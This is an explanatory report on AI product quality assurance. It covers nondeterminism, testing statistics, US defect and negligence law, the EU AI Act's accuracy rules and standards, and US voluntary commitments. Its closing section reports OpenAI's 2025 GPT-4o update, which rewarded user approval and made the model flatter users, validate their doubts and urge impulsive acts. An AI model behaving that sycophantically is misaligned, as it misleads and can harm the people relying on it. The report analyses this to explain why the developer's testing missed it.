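# Quality assurance and liability for faulty AI products

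## What quality and defect mean for an AI product

Quality assurance is the work of deciding what a product must do and checking that it does so. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Both concern defects, but engineers and lawyers mean different things by the word. To an engineer, a defect is a failure to meet a stated requirement. Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, while most American courts recognise three kinds of defect, in manufacture, design and warnings. A product can be defective in only one of these senses. A chatbot that prints dates in the wrong format fails a requirement without injuring anyone, while one that passes all its maker's tests may still give a user dangerous advice.

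An AI product is a product whose behaviour comes largely from a trained model, such as a chatbot, a legal research tool or the software that steers a car. The developer builds the model or system. The deployer, which may be a different company or a single professional, uses it at work or offers it to customers.

### Why factory methods fit badly

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have no equivalent of the drawing with tolerances that a factory inspector uses to check bolts. Their test results can also change from one day to the next, while a bolt's measurements stay the same.

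An AI product can give different outputs for the same input. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. The "temperature" setting controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

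The answers vary because servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token is chosen. When the engineers used code that keeps the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers matched, but a trial job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. Commercial services have the same variation. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero.

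An AI model can answer the same question differently each time. This is harmless if it says "Queens" once and "New York City" the next time, but it matters if one answer in several hundred is unsafe, because a test that asks each question once will probably miss it. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) first scored several models on about 90 safety prompts in the usual shallow way, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero. Broadwater then collected many more answers to the same prompts, at temperatures up to 0.8, and calculated a failure rate per answer. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have quite different failure rates on the deep one.

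The inputs are also open-ended. Users can type anything, in any language, with any document attached, and no specification lists the right response to all of it. Technical standards can set out how a developer should manage quality, but not which outputs are correct. Developers therefore rely on a scoring rule, under which human graders or a second model decide whether an output is acceptable, so the error rate depends partly on the rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. An error rate means little unless it is reported with its criterion and denominator.

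An AI product can change after the customer has bought it. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can retrain it, alter its standing instructions, swap a safety filter or route requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about such changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while making ten documented releases under it. Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. One person scored the providers from public documents and a co-author audited the evidence, so the results don't show how well the companies track versions internally. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, allows it by labelling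 each version with a code computed from its contents.

Changes of this kind can break a customer's product even when no one has changed its code. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which database code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the provider's infrastructure as the likely cause. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure, and a single repeat is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

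### The stages of testing

Developers address these problems with a sequence of tests. Each test is closer to real use than the one before and puts the public at greater risk if something is wrong.

Offline evaluation comes first: the developer runs a fixed set of inputs through the model before release and scores the outputs. It is cheap and repeatable, which makes it the natural place to catch a regression, a change that makes the product worse at something it used to do well. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running every update against two sets, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects new conditions. It also gives a simple measure of drift between version t and the next:

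D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome: answering, declining, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. If 12 requests out of 1,000 get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 1.2%. The developer then needs to review those 12, since some changes will be improvements. D does not count cases where the model answers both times and the second answer is wrong, so the developer has to score correctness separately.

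Expert testing uses people who know where the system is likely to fail, such as doctors, lawyers or security specialists. In red-teaming, its adversarial form, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. But one skilled trial can be strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign of that quality provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. To know that a campaign is that good, a laboratory must try it on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report doing so.

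An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old, and compares the results. It uses real requests, which no offline test set can fully imitate. By Kaur's calculation, however, a comparison needs about 3,700 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that an error rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. The test also detects only what the developer chose to measure. If the developer measures user ratings, a false answer that users like counts as a success.

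In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, monitors it, and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage during the rollout, but a small share also makes rare faults harder to detect. If a product is used a million times a day and a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a 1% release will produce the fault only about once a day, and somebody has to notice and report it.

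Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale. Conventional monitoring tools detect crashes and slow responses but not wrong answers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores that instruction. No error appears, satisfaction scores fall, and weeks pass before anyone finds the pattern. The guide recommends running regression tests continuously and tracking quality scores over time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that when a regulated product's behaviour changes, the maker may have to reassess the product or notify the regulator.

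### What a clean test proves

A product that passes every trial in a test may still have a fairly high error rate. If it fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that a test with no failures does not rule out at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

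Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. For a product with a million uses a day, the rule works out as follows.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on error rate (95%) | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
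| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with 10,000 failures every day.

Common safety tests are near the top of this table. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a clean result on it puts an upper bound of 0.57% on a model's harm rate. A model that fails once in a thousand trials would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Kaur still sees value in tests of this size, which are good at ruling out common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. If someone is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result barely changes the odds.

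All of this assumes that the trials are independent, which test sets seldom are. Test writers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%, or 34,000 failures a day. Kaur treats the formula as approximate, but the correction certainly raises the bound.

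The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. This difference is partly deliberate, since the test sets imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. But a clean result on any test limits the error rate only for inputs like those tested, and sets no limit on failures when customers ask for something else. Real users also write in languages the testers did not try, paste in long documents and carry on conversations for hours. If the provider has changed the model since the test, the result describes a version that is no longer in use.

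### The three legal kinds of defect

When a product failure injures someone in the United States, most states apply legal tests drawn from the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes these summaries of the law, and courts often adopt them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the main provisions. Section 2 of the Third Restatement, from 1998, divides defects into three kinds.

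A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this definition strictly in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007). The driver of a nearly new pickup truck blamed a crash on a faulty rear axle assembly, and a jury awarded $215,380. The court held that a product's failure alone did not prove a defect, and it ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications.

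Most AI errors fit poorly into the category of manufacturing defects, which covers products that differ from what their maker intended. A hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact, usually comes from an intact copy of the model working as built, and every other copy could produce it too. A corrupted file or a server running the wrong settings would fit the category better.

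A design defect lies in the product's intended design, and American courts use two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, from section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In the Third Restatement's version, the injured person must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have restricted or dropped the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. Critics find the consumer-expectations test vague and doubt that juries can apply it to complicated machines.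 Clune answers that modern courts have made it more rigorous, and that it spares injured people from having to prove facts that only the manufacturer knows.

In AI cases, there are arguments for both sides of that dispute. An injured user doesn't need access to a chatbot's training data to say what a reasonable person expects of it, which favours the consumer test. But expectations of a new technology are unsettled, and a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes lets its maker argue that users expected some. Under risk-utility, the user needs to propose an alternative, perhaps a stricter filter or a narrower range of tasks, and the maker will reply that the filter would also block useful answers. The user is in a stronger position after a regression, because the previous version is itself evidence that a safer design was available.

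The third kind, failure to warn, covers products that lacked reasonable instructions or warnings which would have reduced the risk.

Timing complicates all three, because Section 2 judges a product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution". That is a single moment for a ladder, but a hosted model may have gone through several versions since the customer signed up. Abraham and Bucknall's evidence suggests that an outsider often cannot establish which version gave the harmful answer.

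### Carelessness, strict liability and the cost of a fix

An injured person can usually bring a claim in negligence or strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, which the injured person normally has to prove. Strict liability applies to a defective product whether or not its maker was careless. Under Section 402A, it applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". California's Supreme Court had already adopted strict liability for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963, reasoning that people with no power to protect themselves should not bear the cost of defective goods.

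Under strict liability, the injured person must still prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, mentions a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that apparently worked properly, so there was damage but no product defect. In design cases, strict liability is also hard to distinguish from negligence, because a jury that weighs a design's risks against its benefits does much the same thing as a jury that asks whether the maker took reasonable care.

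The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose from a New York pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. The court held that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made its owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

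A hypothetical AI product shows how the Hand formula applies at scale. Its developer knows of a flaw that gives each use a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $500,000 harm, and a fix costs $200,000. The expected harm is 50 cents per use, so it equals the cost of the fix after 400,000 uses, which a popular product may reach in a morning. Over ten million uses, the developer should expect ten such harms, totaling $5 million, or 25 times the cost of the fix. Omitting the fix would therefore be negligent under the formula.

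For a real product, the cost of a fix can go beyond engineering. If a new filter also blocks legitimate requests, the lost value belongs in B, and in this example an average loss of more than 48 cents per use would reverse the result. P is harder to estimate. A test with 300 trials has about a 0.03% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million flaw, and ruling one out takes about three million trials without a failure. A developer will more often learn of such a flaw from user complaints and monitoring than from testing before release, so a negligence case may depend on who received which report, and when.

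### Who bears the loss

AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue one. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the loss must fall on the people and companies around the system. The developer may pay because the design was defective. The deployer may pay because it chose an unsuitable tool or gave it bad instructions. A professional user, such as a doctor or lawyer, may pay for relying on an output without checking it. If one of them has bought insurance, the insurer pays. To set a premium, it needs to estimate the probability of a loss and its size, the same two quantities that appear in Hand's formula. If no claim succeeds, the injured consumer bears the loss.

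Scholars disagree about how often that last outcome will be the wrong one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that existing law can cope because makers answer for defects, users answer for careless use, and not everyone who suffers an accident is owed compensation. Mukherjee and Chang think the autonomy of newer systems hides the human decisions behind a harm and so shields the people who made those decisions. The two articles agree more about the facts than about the remedy. Dickinson accepts that some failures can't be explained, as when a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and investigators can't tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems caused it. In such a case, a rule requiring the injured person to identify the fault largely decides who pays.

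Whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service affects what an injured person must prove and whom they can sue. Strict liability applies to products. If the system is a service, the injured person must generally prove negligence, and the company holds the test results and incident logs that would prove it. If the system is a product, Section 1 of the Third Restatement covers anyone in the business of selling or distributing a defective product, so a deployer that sells a developer's model to the public could be strictly liable for a flaw it did not create and could not have found.

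For decades, the legal definition of "product" favoured software companies. The Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", along with other items whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Sanchez (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reads this as including some intangible things but excluding services. The American Law Institute reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the software in a case under New Jersey's product liability statute was not a product. The usual reasoning, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Courts Redefining Software as Product Generates New Risks*, is that software is intangible, that companies license it more often than they sell it, and that its failures look more like bad service than like a broken part.

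That position is weakening. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing in the legal press, describe a shift in mindset from service to product that began with lawsuits against social media companies and has now reached chatbots. In the social media litigation, a federal court in California looked at individual functions of the platforms and asked whether each was more like a physical product than like ideas or expression. A federal court in Florida instead considered the dating app Grindr as a whole in a 2024 ruling, which Bexis (2025) recounts on a blog for product liability lawyers. The court looked at how the company had designed, mass-marketed and made money from the app, and concluded that it was a product. It was ruling on a motion to dismiss, an early stage at which the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so it decided only that the strict liability claim could go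 ahead.

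## How the EU AI Act and technical standards set required quality

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements that certain AI systems must meet before they go on sale, whereas product liability cases begin after someone has been hurt. The Act states broad requirements, technical standards supply the detail, and developers have to show that their systems comply. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act's drafters borrowed this approach from European product safety rules.

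The strictest quality rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for loans, and safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not high-risk, and a research tool sold to lawyers usually is not either. Cars are approved under a separate law.

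### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life. A robust system keeps working properly despite errors, faults and inconsistent inputs. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must also declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical level for any of these qualities. Under its second paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

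The choice of metric matters a great deal. Suppose a company tests its recruitment software on 1,000 applications, of which 100 come from qualified people. The software selects 80 of the qualified applicants and 90 of the unqualified ones. It has handled 890 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 89%, while a program that rejected everyone would score 90%. The accuracy figure does not show that the software rejected one in five qualified applicants, which matters most to applicants, or that more than half of the people it selected are unqualified, which matters most to the employer.

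Article 9, on risk management, goes a little further. The developer must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. In the recruitment example, the company might decide that the software may miss at most 5% of qualified applicants, and the version above would then fail. The company chooses that limit itself, and a regulator who finds it too loose can object but has no official figure to cite.

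Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has turned Article 15 of the Act into a yes-or-no checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. One item is whether the developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. Another is whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A system could satisfy both items whether it misses 2% or 20% of qualified applicants.

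### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

Standards bodies are responsible for defining "appropriate" more precisely. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness, risk management and quality management. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing this work. The two bodies set it up in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee's working groups write a draft, and the national organisations comment on it during the enquiry stage. A standard's number has the prefix "prEN" until the standard is final, when the prefix changes to "EN".

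Publishing a standard does not give it legal effect under the Act. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard in the full legal sense. According to the European Commission's standardisation request, if a high-risk system conforms to a cited standard, the authorities must presume that it meets whichever requirements in Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a standard on logging is no evidence of accuracy. A developer may also ignore the standards and prove compliance in some other way, which is usually harder.

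This arrangement gives committees outside government a large say in what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry also covered how inclusive the process was. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard itself before citing it.

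### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 provides different routes for different systems:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam scoring, credit rating and most other stand-alone uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or an outside body, as the developer chooses |
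| Biometric systems where such standards are missing or only partly applied | An outside body |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, often an outside body |

The outside bodies, called notified bodies, are testing and certification organisations that national authorities approve for this task and supervise. The developer pays for the assessment.

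For most stand-alone systems, the company that chose the metric and the threshold also decides whether the system passed. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years and show it to regulators on request, and it faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it breaches its duties. These rules deter companies from skipping the tests, but they are less effective at deterring them from choosing an easy test, because what counts as "appropriate" is open to argument.

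A developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned and documented in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This rule is easier to follow for a company that controls its own model than for one that builds on a hosted model, because the host could update the model without notice and push the product below its declared accuracy. Article 25 addresses this by requiring a written agreement under which the supplier gives the developer the information and technical access it needs to comply.

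### Duties before and after sale

Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process. The developer identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. These must specify which tests the company runs before, during and after development, and how often.

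The next two duties begin once the product is in use. Under Article 72, the developer follows a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. In the recruitment example, it might ask employers to have people review a random sample of rejected applications each month. If the share of qualified applicants in the sample rises, the developer uses that result to update the risk assessment under Article 9.

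Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is a failure that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report it as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure. Most wrong outputs are far less serious than this. If the recruitment tool misjudges an applicant through ordinary error, the mistake counts in the monitoring data but nobody has to report it, whereas rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin could be a reportable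 breach of equality law.

These duties also produce test reports, monitoring data and incident reports, which an injured person would want as evidence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

### What the standards require

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the new standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, aimed mainly at Article 17. It applies to any sector.

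ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards organisations, is a similar standard for companies anywhere in the world. A company that adopts it sets objectives for its AI work, assesses the risks and the likely effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An independent certifier can then check that it does so. ISO/IEC 42001 differs from EN 18286 mainly in defining risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives rather than the health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act protects. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the Act, so a certificate may help a company organise its work but does not give it a presumption of compliance.

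Both standards concern a company's process, so meeting either one shows that the company plans its tests, runs them and acts on the results, but not how often its product is wrong. Two companies could hold the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one's software misses 2% of qualified applicants and the other's misses 20%, so long as each set a target, tested against it and kept the records. Process certification still has some value, because a company with no procedure for testing updates is more likely to release one that makes its product worse. But a buyer who wants to know the error rate has to ask for the test results. Some private certification schemes, created to support insurance for AI agents, also test the product itself.

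ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends a general list of software quality characteristics to AI products. It adds, among others, robustness, transparency, the user's ability to control the system and an operator's ability to intervene. Its treatment of correctness also allows for some rate of error in machine-learning systems, which the developer has to measure carefully, whereas a wrong result in conventional software is normally a bug to fix. The standard provides a vocabulary for stating quality requirements but leaves the required level to whoever writes them.

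Other ISO/IEC documents deal with testing. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes work on evaluating the quality of AI systems, testing them, and using mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. The testing work began with a 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, which addresses the problem that testers often don't know the right answer. One remedy it describes is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, testers may not know whether an applicant deserves a score of 71 or 74, but changing only the applicant's name should leave the score the same. If the score changes, the tester has found a fault without needing to know the correct score.

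None of these documents sets a maximum error rate. The planned European standard on accuracy probably won't either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for AI systems in every sector. One limit could hardly suit both exam scoring and surgical robots, so the committee is more likely to prescribe how developers choose, measure and report accuracy. Numerical limits work for narrow tasks with a clear right answer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies fingerprint and face readers only if they accept the wrong person less than once in 10,000 attempts. No comparable figure exists for a system that judges job applications, partly because people disagree about which applicants are qualified.

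### The 2026 delay

Developers of stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, and those whose AI forms part of a regulated product by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first deadline to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

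According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 9, 15 and 17. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are elsewhere in the Act, but they should have little practical effect before the new dates, because they concern only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed.

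Progress on the standards is uneven. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Drafts sent out for enquiry in May 2026 include CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers cybersecurity, and the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and gives the same date for robustness.

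| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 |
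| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published in 2023, not cited under the Act |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics | Published in 2023, not cited under the Act |

The committee probably has earlier work to build on. DIN still lists a combined part on accuracy and robustness, begun in September 2025, but the listing's abstract now describes transparency. The committee seems to have moved accuracy and robustness into separate projects. EN 18286 took about a year to go from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft to citation. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to go out for enquiry around the end of 2026 to be useful by December 2027. If it comes later, developers will again have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means, and developers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

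The case for the delay rests on this shortage of standards. They were due in August 2025, as Adam Leon Smith noted in a newsletter when CEN-CENELEC postponed them to 2026. The second recital of the omnibus regulation states that delays in the standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, a small company would have to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret Article 15, and could later find that a regulator read it differently. The law blog Data Protection Report also describes the new dates as giving the standards committee time to publish.

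One criticism of the delay is that the Act's duties are excessive and will still be excessive in 2027. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought itself time.

The opposite objection is that people lose protection in the meantime. For another 16 months, a company can sell recruitment or credit software in the EU without meeting Article 15. Some of this effect will outlast the delay, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems. The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications", which Article 41 allows when the standards bodies miss their deadline. That would also have taken time,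 and the Commission has less technical expertise than the committees, so the specifications might not have been ready by August 2026. But the shortage of standards supports a short delay better than it supports any particular length of delay, and because work on accuracy standards started late, the same argument could return in 2027.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends testing a system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and documenting the results. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds specific risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. The framework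 leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. A European developer also proposes its own threshold, but must defend it to a regulator that can fine the company.

In September 2026 the largest AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a four-point plan of further commitments with the White House. The plan centres on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine under the accord itself. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal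 controls and reviews by company boards to follow by 31 January 2027.

The accord applies to six companies and concerns the safety of their most advanced models, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to any developer whose system has a high-risk use, however simple the model. An auditor of internal controls, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, examines a process. The auditor can establish that a laboratory tests its models and that the results reach the board, but even a good report would not give customers an error rate.

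The accord also does not settle who is qualified to do the auditing. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a giant loophole in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, asks for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work in the business that such rules would protect, but the comparison with Europe supports them, because a notified body there needs a national authority's approval before it can assess anything. The American deadlines add a practical difficulty, because the companies must choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due.

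## Two chatbot faults that their makers' tests missed

The EU's high-risk rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot, so its developer decides which qualities to test and how good the results must be. Two developers have published detailed accounts, which engineers call post-mortems, of faults that their tests missed. OpenAI described an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and Anthropic described three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. Companies choose what to include in a post-mortem, but these two give causes and dates that outsiders could not have supplied.

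### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please the user is known as sycophancy. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

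The fault came from training. OpenAI updates a model by first showing it good responses to imitate, and then by reinforcement learning. In the second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

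The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user shares a poor business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w in total and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher if w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody has told it to flatter. OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights.

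The update also changed how the model used newer data and details from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have been enough to cause the fault.

### What each review stage showed

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual checks before release.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
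| Offline evaluation | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluation | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | The small group of users seemed to like it |

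None of these stages measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

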